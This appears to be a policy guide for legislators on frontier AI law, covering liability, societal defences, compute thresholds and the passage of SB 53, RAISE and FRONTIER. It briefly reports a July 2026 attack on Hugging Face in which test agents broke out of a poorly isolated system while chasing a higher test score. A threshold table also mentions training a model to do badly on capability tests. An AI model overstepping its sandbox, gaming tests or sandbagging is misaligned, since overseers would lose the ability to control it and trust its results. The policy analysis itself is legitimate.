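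LawAI considers the effect on innovation the best argument against strict liability. It answers that developers would only be paying for the harm they cause, but this is incomplete because a developer usually keeps only part of the value it creates. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to the public, earns its developer $10 billion in profit and causes $20 billion of harm. The public gains $80 billion overall, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 billion and might never release the model. That risk is a good reason to limit strict liability to catastrophic harm, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does, and to leave ordinary accidents to negligence law.

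Some legislators would reduce liability instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed their models' specifications and how they trained those models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements.

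Such a shield might persuade companies to disclose more. However, a merely careless developer would owe its victims nothing, even after a catastrophe, and the company would write its own protocol. A legislator inclined to accept this trade should at least require an outsider to judge whether the protocol is good enough.

### Defences that work against anyone's AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules for developers become harder to enforce as more people learn to build capable models. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3. A government cannot easily supervise every organization that, in a few years, will be able to build today's best models.

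They recommend that society also prepare for harmful uses of AI that nobody prevents. It can make attacks harder to attempt and less likely to succeed, and limit the damage from those that do. For example, a company could hide its employees' email addresses from criminals, train employees to recognize fraudulent messages, and restrict access to its most sensitive files. Such defences work equally well whether the attacker uses an American, Chinese or open-weight model. They also let developers offer more capabilities, since a model that knows virology is useful to medical students and less dangerous if terrorists cannot buy the DNA they need.

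**DNA screening.** A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous viruses and toxins, and ask the customer about any match. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily, but a terrorist can look for one that doesn't, or order short pieces from several companies and join them. Screening software also needs regular updates. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. An updated program caught about 97 percent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

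The United States had no general requirement to screen orders as of summer 2026. A 2024 federal framework covered only buyers with federal research money, and a 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace it. Britain's guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, in a biotechnology law that the European Parliament and member states still had to approve. These rules are changing, so an aide should check the status of each before drafting. A national legislator can propose a general duty to screen, and a minister can often act sooner by refusing research grants to laboratories that buy from suppliers that don't screen orders.

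**Patching critical software.** AI can help attackers find flaws in software, but it can also help its maintainers fix them first. In a 2025 contest organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems searched for and patched planted flaws at an average cost of about $152 a task. Installing the patches is often harder. A hospital scanner may run on software that its maker no longer updates, and a small water company may have nobody who can test whether a patch will shut down its pumps. A mayor can start by ordering a list of the programs that essential city services depend on and who updates each one.

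Much of this software is open-source, and a few unpaid volunteers may maintain a program that thousands of companies use. Governments can pay these volunteers. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund had invested more than €20 million in about 60 such projects by late 2024. Legislators can also make it easier for companies to warn one another about attacks. According to Roll Call (2026), a draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, before FRONTIER, would extend the US law on sharing cyber-threat information through fiscal year 2035.

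An emergency plan should name the official in charge, list people at each AI company and cloud provider who answer the phone at night, and state who has legal authority to disconnect a data center and how officials will communicate if their usual network fails. Officials who rehearse the plan will quickly find any wrong phone numbers. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest spare capacity in critical infrastructure, rapid repair plans and compensation for victims. A minister or governor can order an emergency plan without new legislation.

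**Public testing and research.** Companies have little reason to pay for research that mainly helps their competitors or might delay their own products. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by the companies or by contractors they chose. It proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators, which would also ease the conflict of interest when a company pays its own auditor. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft would have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. A later administration could not then have abolished CAISI without going to Congress.

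The costs below are rough. Those for inspectors, engineers and rehearsals are simple calculations that assume $250,000 a year for an inspector and $300,000 for an engineer, including overheads.

| Defence | Who can start it | Rough public cost |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | A national legislator, by bill; a minister, through conditions on research grants | $5 million a year for 20 inspectors; suppliers pay for the screening itself |
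| Patching | A minister, with a repair fund; a mayor, with a list of the city's software | $30 million a year for 100 engineers; a few weeks of staff time for the list |
| Emergency plan | A minister, governor or mayor | About $250,000 for a two-day rehearsal with 50 officials and a contractor |
| Testing institute | A minister, or a legislator on a budget committee | Up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024; an initial £100 million for the British one in 2023 |
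| Safety research | The same people, or a research agency | Any amount; a British fund for alignment research began with about £15 million in 2025 |

Even the most expensive of these defences costs far less than a frontier developer spends on computing, so a legislator can justify them without believing in extreme risks. But better patching may not help much against a superintelligence that finds flaws faster than people can install fixes. Bernardi and colleagues recommend these defences to complement rules on developers, not replace them.

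### The case for few new rules

Some people would rely on defences like these and on existing law instead of adding rules for AI developers. The best-known version of this view is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean like electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under human control.

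Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving an AI model, building useful products with it and getting people to change how they work. The last step is the slowest. Factory owners took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where a mistake could kill someone, since hospitals and airlines already face strict rules and lawsuits. A model can therefore improve quickly in tests while society still has years to adjust.

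Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between what an AI can do and how much power people give it. Engineers have long controlled systems they do not fully trust by limiting the systems' permissions, monitoring them and adding cut-off switches. They think most businesses will use such controls because losing control of an AI would be expensive. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, and expect a badly behaved system to fail at small tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones.

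Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions on development, partly because a model often lacks the information needed to identify a harmful request. A fraudulent email can look just like an honest one, so an email provider that sees who is sending it, and to how many people, has a better chance of stopping it than the model that wrote it. Restrictions would also require governments to watch a growing number of developers. If the restrictions worked, a few companies would control the technology, and a single failure could affect everyone who depended on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify restrictions with these drawbacks.

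They do support government action, including research funding, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, because these measures help whichever forecast is right. Their position is closer to California's SB 53 than to that of a company that wants no rules.

In *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, Dean Ball (2025) drafted a bill for people who hold a similar view. It would require transparency from frontier developers and strengthen the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, as a way to hold them accountable. It would also create a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules. An advantage of the common law is that judges respond to actual harm, while regulators have to guess what harm might occur. But this means judges usually act only after someone has been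 hurt, and a judgment against a company is worth little if the company cannot pay.

Another argument is that early rules protect the largest companies. An outside audit that costs $3 million takes 0.01 percent of revenue from a company that brings in $30 billion a year, and 10 percent from one that brings in $30 million, so the larger company may even welcome the requirement. The size thresholds in California, New York and FRONTIER weaken this argument, and large companies do not always welcome such rules. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, objected to the compulsory audits and data sharing in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

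Rules can also delay useful products, and voters rarely notice this kind of harm. If a hospital gets a diagnostic tool a year late, the patients it would have saved do not know that the delay harmed them. Supporters of a single federal standard add that companies waste effort complying with different state laws, as the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains.

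Finally, legislators may regulate the wrong thing. According to CSIS, the European Union "scrambled to modify its AI Act" in 2023 to cover generative models, which the original proposal was not written for. Opponents of early rules see this as a warning about regulating technology that is still changing. Supporters can reply that because the EU already had a bill to amend, it had rules for these models sooner than most governments did.

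### What July 2026 does to the argument

A defender of the normal-technology view can explain the July attack with few concessions. A badly isolated test system and missed warning signs are ordinary security failures with familiar remedies, and the agents were trying to raise their test score, not gain power. Models can also complete increasingly long software tasks, but this is consistent with the view because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow adoption rather than slow improvement.

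Critics can reply that slow adoption offers no protection against an internal model like the one behind most of the attack, because hospitals and airlines had no chance to be cautious about it. If both OpenAI and Anthropic failed to apply well-known controls to some of their most capable models, the existence of good controls is not very reassuring, and a legislator might reasonably require companies to use them.

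In July 2025, members of the AI Futures Project and the blogger Scott Alexander had already questioned the premise that adoption will be slow. They argued that people start using AI at work long before their employers approve it. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, which takes place in companies that adopt new models immediately. If they are right, society could have months to adjust rather than the years that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

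The two camps still agree on more than their titles suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined members of the AI Futures Project in publishing a list of views they share. They agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that companies should not put today's AI in charge of critical systems. They also supported transparency and more government capacity to track AI, and thought that a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research inside one company would be bad. A legislator who opposes new rules could therefore vote for incident reports and a larger testing institute while still opposing licences. She could also write down now what would change her mind, such as evidence that AI was doing most of a leading company's research and that few people were checking the results.

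## Writing a rule that keeps working as the technology changes

Whatever position a legislator chooses, the law must be worded so that it still applies to models nobody has built yet. Professional drafters can do most of this work, but she should check a few choices herself because they determine whether the law has any effect: whom it covers, what triggers a duty, who may change the definitions, when the rule starts and ends, and who will enforce it. Apart from one piece of arithmetic, none of this needs technical training.

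A rule that covers the right company can still fail if the wrong events trigger the company's duties. For example, California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

### Counting training operations

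California's law, New York's law and the July text of the FRONTIER Act all use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. All three set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.

The number of operations needed to train a model can be roughly estimated from its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, so training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. *Scaling laws as governance clocks* links this rule of thumb to a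 2020 paper led by Kaplan. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is over 300 times higher.

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. The company then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning to make the model better at programming. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model crosses the threshold if the law counts later training.

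The definition in California's law, as given on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The U.S. House of Representatives text of FRONTIER has nearly the same wording. A bill that mentioned only "the original training run" would leave this model out.

Both definitions still have gaps. A company can train a small new model on the answers of a much larger one, a method called distillation, and neither definition clearly includes the computation used to train the larger model or produce its answers. A drafter could add that computation. Models that get better results by working longer on each question are harder to cover, because the extra computation takes place after training.

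### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer. He wrote that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high, and that better methods explained most of the recent growth in what models can do. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that someone at Anthropic then clarified that the figure includes later training, so these models stay below the threshold even under California's broad definition.

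Anthropic itself is probably still covered. Under the definitions in California, New York and FRONTIER, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are above it. But many of the duties apply to each model separately, so Anthropic would not have to publish a report when it released a model below the threshold, or tell the government if it lost control of one. Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could not normally issue an emergency order against such a model either.

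Nesov also guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below the threshold, an outsider's estimate based partly on their prices. If he is right, two of the four incidents Anthropic disclosed this summer (with Opus 4.6 and 4.7) involved models that none of these laws would treat as frontier models, so the incident rules would not have applied even if the attacks had killed someone.

A regulator could not easily have discovered this, because a company whose models are all below the threshold never has to report how much computation it used. An amendment could require any company that trains a model above a tenth of the threshold to report that figure to the regulator in confidence. Companies already track this number, so reporting it would cost them very little.

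Compute thresholds are still useful because a company can work out before training whether it will cross one, which gives both the company and the regulator time to prepare. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures. In the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day need legislation too.

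### Whether the number should rise or fall

Lawmakers who want to cover only the leading developers should let the threshold rise as the largest training runs grow. Otherwise the law will gradually cover ordinary companies too. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds.

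A threshold meant to cover every model capable of a certain kind of harm has to fall as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that these methods become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

FRONTIER's sponsors seem to have wanted the second kind of threshold but written the first. Under the July text, a new Commerce Department official must set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, and must consider improvements in algorithms. But the official may only increase it. The official has to review it at least every two years, and in that time the computation needed for a dangerous ability could fall by a factor of 36. Only Congress could then lower the threshold. Replacing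 "increase" with "adjust" would let the official lower it too, and Congress could set a minimum so that the official could not extend the law to every start-up.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to low thresholds such as the 10²⁵ FLOPs in Anthropic's draft bill. In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In late November he added that the leading models use about 100 times as much computation as the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He is right that more companies will cross a fixed threshold over time. But Kaplan's figures, published four days after the November remark, weaken his comparison, because some models that advanced the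 frontier used less than ten times the threshold.

On December 7, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold to 10²⁵, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Who may change the definitions

California's legislature kept this power. The Department of Technology must recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but an analysis for the California Assembly records an amendment that removed that provision.

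This approach lets elected members decide which businesses the law covers, but it is slow. The department stopped taking public comments for its first report on June 1, six months before Kaplan published his figures. It can still consider the figures, but a bill that passes in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028.

As a compromise, the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the rules should not apply to it. An American bill that gives an agency similar powers should spell them out, because federal judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws after a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

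### Alternatives to counting computation

SB 53 gives the Department of Technology three useful tests for any new definition. A developer should be able to tell early, ideally before training, whether the law will apply. This should be simple to determine, and outsiders should be able to verify it. No single trigger passes all three tests and also closely tracks the level of danger.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | How a company could avoid it | Whom it could cover needlessly |
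|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Yes | Only with the company's records | Use better methods, or train on a larger model's answers | A company that trains a weak model inefficiently |
| Revenue | Yes | Easily, if the company is listed | Spend years on research without selling anything | A large firm that uses AI only for routine work |
| Research spending | Usually | With a financial audit | Label research as customer service, or have a partner pay for it | A maker of self-driving cars |
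| Measured capability | No | Yes, if testers get the model | Train the model to do badly on the test | A model that excels at mathematics and little else |
| Designation by an agency | No | Yes, if the agency publishes its reasons | Withhold information, lobby or sue | A company the government dislikes |

Revenue is the easiest to verify, but it is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product would avoid SB 53's heavier duties no matter how capable its models were.

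Research spending is a better guide. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Performing 10²⁶ operations on rented H100 chips would cost about $140 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. Some of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers, but a company can do a great deal of AI work without any one model crossing the threshold.

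FRONTIER applies its spending tests only to developers that have already trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company could spend $40 billion a year and have no obligations under the bill if it kept every model just below that threshold.

A capability trigger comes closest to what lawmakers care about. Ho and colleagues' method puts results from many benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale, so a regulator can compare two models even if they took different tests. A law could then cover every model above a certain score. But a model is scored only after training, when the company's staff may already be using it, and a high general score does not show that a model can help make a weapon. Most benchmarks also become too easy within years or even months, so the law would have to name someone to keep the scale up to date.

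Drafters can combine triggers so that each covers the others' weaknesses. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists six measures of a company's size, including a valuation over $10 billion and more than 500 AI employees, and adds a separate test of what the company's systems can do. SB 27, a simpler California bill introduced on December 7, would apply its main limits to a developer that has spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and has trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

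This combination is probably the best now available. The low compute threshold covers efficient models, such as most Claude models, and the spending test addresses much of Sacks's objection about start-ups. The combination would still miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, so the duty to report serious incidents should apply to every model above the lower threshold, whatever its developer spends.

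### An office created in one definition

FRONTIER would assign most of its duties to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the verifiers, receive the incident reports and review the thresholds. Yet the July text creates the post only in its list of definitions, in one sentence that lets the Commerce Secretary fill it. Unlike the department's other under secretaries, this one would not need Senate confirmation.

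Critics point out that the bill has no section establishing an office, authorizes no budget for one and gives it no special power to hire experts. The earlier June draft was more practical because it would have given most of these duties to CAISI, which already tests models. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for three years and allowed higher pay for technical staff. The July text does not mention CAISI.

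The official would also have little time. FRONTIER allows 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing rules for verifiers, and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. Federal agencies take about 100 days on average to hire someone. The bill requires public notice and comment on each rule, and a comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days. If the office hired its first employees in the average time, they would have 20 to 50 days left to draft the rules and answer the comments.

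If the deadline were missed, companies would still have to publish frameworks a year after the bill became law, but there might be no federal minimum for them to meet. A law meant to go further than California's would then, in effect, leave companies to set their own standards.

Supporters can reasonably reply that Congress often funds agencies through separate spending bills, and that a department can lend staff to a new office. A legislator should ask them to name the staff and the spending bill. She should also check whether Trahan's revised version provides funding and staff. If it does not, she could propose moving the duties back to CAISI, with a budget and the authority to pay experts more. That would be quicker than building a new office.

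### When the rule starts and ends

Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if that happened in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. That is a long wait when the best AI agents went from half-hour programming tasks to day-long ones in about a year.

The government has good reasons to wait, since it has to hire evaluators and write safety standards first. The European Union postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI partly because standards were late.

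A drafter can avoid much of this problem by giving each duty its own start date. A company does not need a federal standard to report an incident, keep its test records or name a person for officials to call at night. Those duties could start 60 days after the bill becomes law. Government evaluators could start working in the companies as soon as the agency hired them, even if they could only observe at first.

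The law should also state what happens if the agency misses a deadline. In 1984 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency deadlines for setting standards on treating hazardous waste, and banned companies from burying the waste if the agency missed them. This gave industry a reason to want the standards finished. An AI law could provide that, until the standards exist, a company may not weaken its current safety framework without the agency's consent.

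A California law ordinarily takes effect the following January, unless two-thirds of the members vote to make it urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Some laws take much longer, such as the state's law to register AI auditors, which has passed but won't require registration until 2029. The governor has ordered agencies to speed up this law and a related one (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). SB 27's limits would begin on April 1, 2027, so its sponsors will probably need the two-thirds vote.

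A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It makes them reconsider powers that may have become useless or that officials have abused. But it also lets opponents end a law by doing nothing. In September 2025 the US law that helps companies share information about cyberattacks expired during a budget dispute despite support in both parties, and Congress did not revive it until November.

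Sunset clauses therefore suit the strongest powers, such as emergency orders and limits on development, better than incident reporting. Congress could let those powers expire after three years and require the agency to publish a review of how it has used them six months before they expire. The reporting duties would continue, so members would have evidence when they voted on renewal.

### Questions to put to any draft

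An aide can take this list through a bill in an afternoon and ask its sponsor about whatever is missing.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which companies and models would this cover today, by name? | The sponsor cannot give a list |
| Does it count later training, and the computation used to make training data? | Only "the training run" counts |
| Does it cover models that only the company's staff use? | Every duty begins when the company releases a model |
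| When would the first report on the July attack have been due? | Never, or only after a death or injury |
| How would a company's own engineer get around it? | Nobody has asked one |
| Who can change the numbers, and in which direction? | An official "may increase" them |
| What limits that official's power? | No written reasons, and no appeal |
| Which duties start within 60 days? | All of them wait for new rules |
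| What applies if the agency misses its deadline? | Nothing |
| Which parts expire, and what evidence will members have by then? | The reporting duties expire along with the powers |
| Who appoints the head of the office, and who can dismiss them? | The office appears only in the definitions |
| How many staff will it have, at what pay, and from which budget? | The bill contains no figure |
| Do the cross-references lead anywhere? | FRONTIER's July text cites "subsection (l)" of a section whose parts have numbers, not letters |

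## Getting a measure adopted

Even a well-written bill may never come to a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. The obstacles at this stage are mostly political, so a legislator with no technical training can help a great deal. She probably already knows what the committee chair wants and which colleagues keep their word.

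### From draft to vote

In Congress, staff lawyers turn a member's idea into legal text. The member collects co-sponsors and introduces the bill, and her chamber refers it to one or more committees. A committee can hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and on whether to recommend the bill. The chamber's leaders decide whether the full chamber votes on it. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate, so a party with 53 seats needs at least seven votes from outside the party. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it.

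A committee chair can stop a bill by not scheduling it. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that neither Jay Obernolte nor Lori Trahan, who led the work on the FRONTIER Act, had a leadership post on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its chair, Brett Guthrie, was at least open to the subject. He said on July 1 that Congress needed a workable AI framework before the end of the year (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). But the House also referred the bill to the Science Committee, so the sponsors had a second chair to persuade.

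Members who can't get their own bill scheduled can often amend one that is already moving. When the House Science Committee considered a bill on preparing federal data for AI training, Representative April McClain Delaney, a Democrat in the minority, proposed that the bill's guidelines follow privacy law. The committee accepted her amendment on a voice vote and approved the bill 29 to 0. She needed to know that the bill was about to pass and that hardly anyone would object to her change, but she didn't need to know how to train a model.

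Co-sponsors are most valuable when they bring votes that the sponsor can't get herself. Obernolte, who wrote the June draft with Trahan, chairs the House Republican Policy Committee. This gave the draft real weight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The draft also included the text of a dozen existing bills, listed by DLA Piper, so the members who wrote those bills had a reason to want it passed. The House Democratic Commission on AI still opposed the draft within hours, although two of the commission's co-chairs, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, had written bills included in it. Sponsors should ask colleagues what would make them oppose a whole package, as well as what they would like to see in it.

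### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why a proposal can stall for years and then pass within weeks. He described three "streams" that develop mostly separately: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have prepared, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when all three favor the same measure. It usually closes soon, so someone has to connect the streams before it does. Some windows open predictably, such as when an old law expires, while others follow a shock.

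Perry and Uuk (2019) applied this account to AI risk in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*. They noted that a condition becomes a policy problem only when people find it intolerable and think the government can and should do something about it. They also expected safety standards to interest mainly regulators, experts and businesses, because the public rarely follows regulation. This expectation was reasonable in 2019, but campaign groups now buy advertisements about AI laws.

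The events of 2026 fit Kingdon's account fairly well. Steidler, who supported the June draft, wrote in *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* that Anthropic's Mythos model was essential to understanding why the country needed a law. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced FRONTIER two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face. One of the six, Representative Erin Houchin, cited the incident in her statement. They could act so quickly because they had already spent seven weeks revising their text.

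The problem now had a proposed solution, but political conditions did not yet favor passing it. By mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The next day, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The shocks of 2026 had made AI bills much easier to introduce than to pass, and in early December Congress still had not passed FRONTIER or any of its rivals.

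Kingdon's account can explain this failure, but it could have explained a success just as easily, because nobody can predict how long a window will stay open. It works better as a checklist, because a sponsor who identifies which of the three streams is missing will know whether to work on the text, publicity or winning over the majority leader.

Predictable opportunities to pass a bill are easier to plan for. The June draft included an extension of the law on sharing cyber-threat information, which was due to expire at the end of September. A deadline like that can force leaders to find time for a bill. FRONTIER contained only the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department, which made it easier to explain but left it without a deadline.

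### California's second attempt

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The California Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. Opposition grew as the bill came closer to becoming law. Google, Meta and OpenAI objected, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

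Wiener made concessions in August. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for similar changes, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16.

The concessions had won over a company, but the bill still needed Governor Gavin Newsom's approval. In mid-September he said publicly that he worried it might discourage open-source developers, and on September 29 he vetoed it. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

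Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties only on companies with high revenue, so his stated objection probably did not decide the matter. The requirements on companies had changed much more. SB 53 had no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, and Wiener removed outside audits from it in the last weeks. That left mainly disclosure, incident reports and some protection for whistleblowers.

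Wiener had also handled the governor differently. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with little more than whistleblower protection and a public computing project, then waited for the experts' advice. In June they recommended transparency and incident reporting. Wiener added both to his bill on July 9, eight days after the US Senate refused to block state AI laws. To veto SB 53, Newsom would have had to reject advice he had requested. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and other companies resisted it much less than they had resisted SB 1047.

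Wiener gave up a lot to get the governor's signature on SB 53, as became clear when the law did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack. But a vetoed bill would not have required one either, and California's legislators can now build on SB 53. Two bills introduced in December 2026 would do that.

### What New York conceded

In New York, the governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it in the next session. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after they agreed to changes.

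They gave up a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, accepted maximum fines a tenth of what the legislature had passed, and adopted most of California's definitions. In return they kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new state office to oversee developers. A legislator can prepare for this kind of negotiation by deciding early which clauses she would refuse to trade. It is easier to raise a fine in a later budget year than to get a second chance at creating an office.

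### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft, a text that members publish for comment before they introduce it. The 269-page draft also covered jobs, education and cybersecurity. Its most disputed clause would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years.

The draft's opponents had little else in common. Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reports, while the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no". Industry groups liked the override but disliked the audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI rules, began running ads in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts days before the draft came out, according to Roll Call's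 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Trahan's office used a gentler word, saying the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noticed that the text made no distinction between federalizing a law and overriding it. Opponents usually read a bill closely, so such euphemisms seldom help for long.

The sponsors spent the next seven weeks taking comments. They narrowed the override to disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk, tightened the audit rules, and left out the parts on jobs and education. All six members who had released the draft introduced the new bill on July 23. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the first version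 so that the sponsors could develop a better one. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed one that "can actually pass".

Several critics came to support FRONTIER. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who thought it was meaningfully better than the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, but expected passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift". A sponsor's press release naturally leaves out people who still object, though many of the people this one quotes asked for further changes.

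Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's later revision, probably because it would leave stronger state laws in force. In July the sponsors had promised a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, which was the bill's main appeal to Republicans and companies. Trahan's revision drops that standard to satisfy Democrats and safety groups. The two may also disagree about other clauses, but a sponsor who removes the provision that attracted a cosponsor is likely to lose that cosponsor's support.

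Time is also short because this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will expire. Trahan and Obernolte could reintroduce FRONTIER the same week, but it would need new committee referrals and, very likely, new negotiations.

### Preemption as the price of a deal

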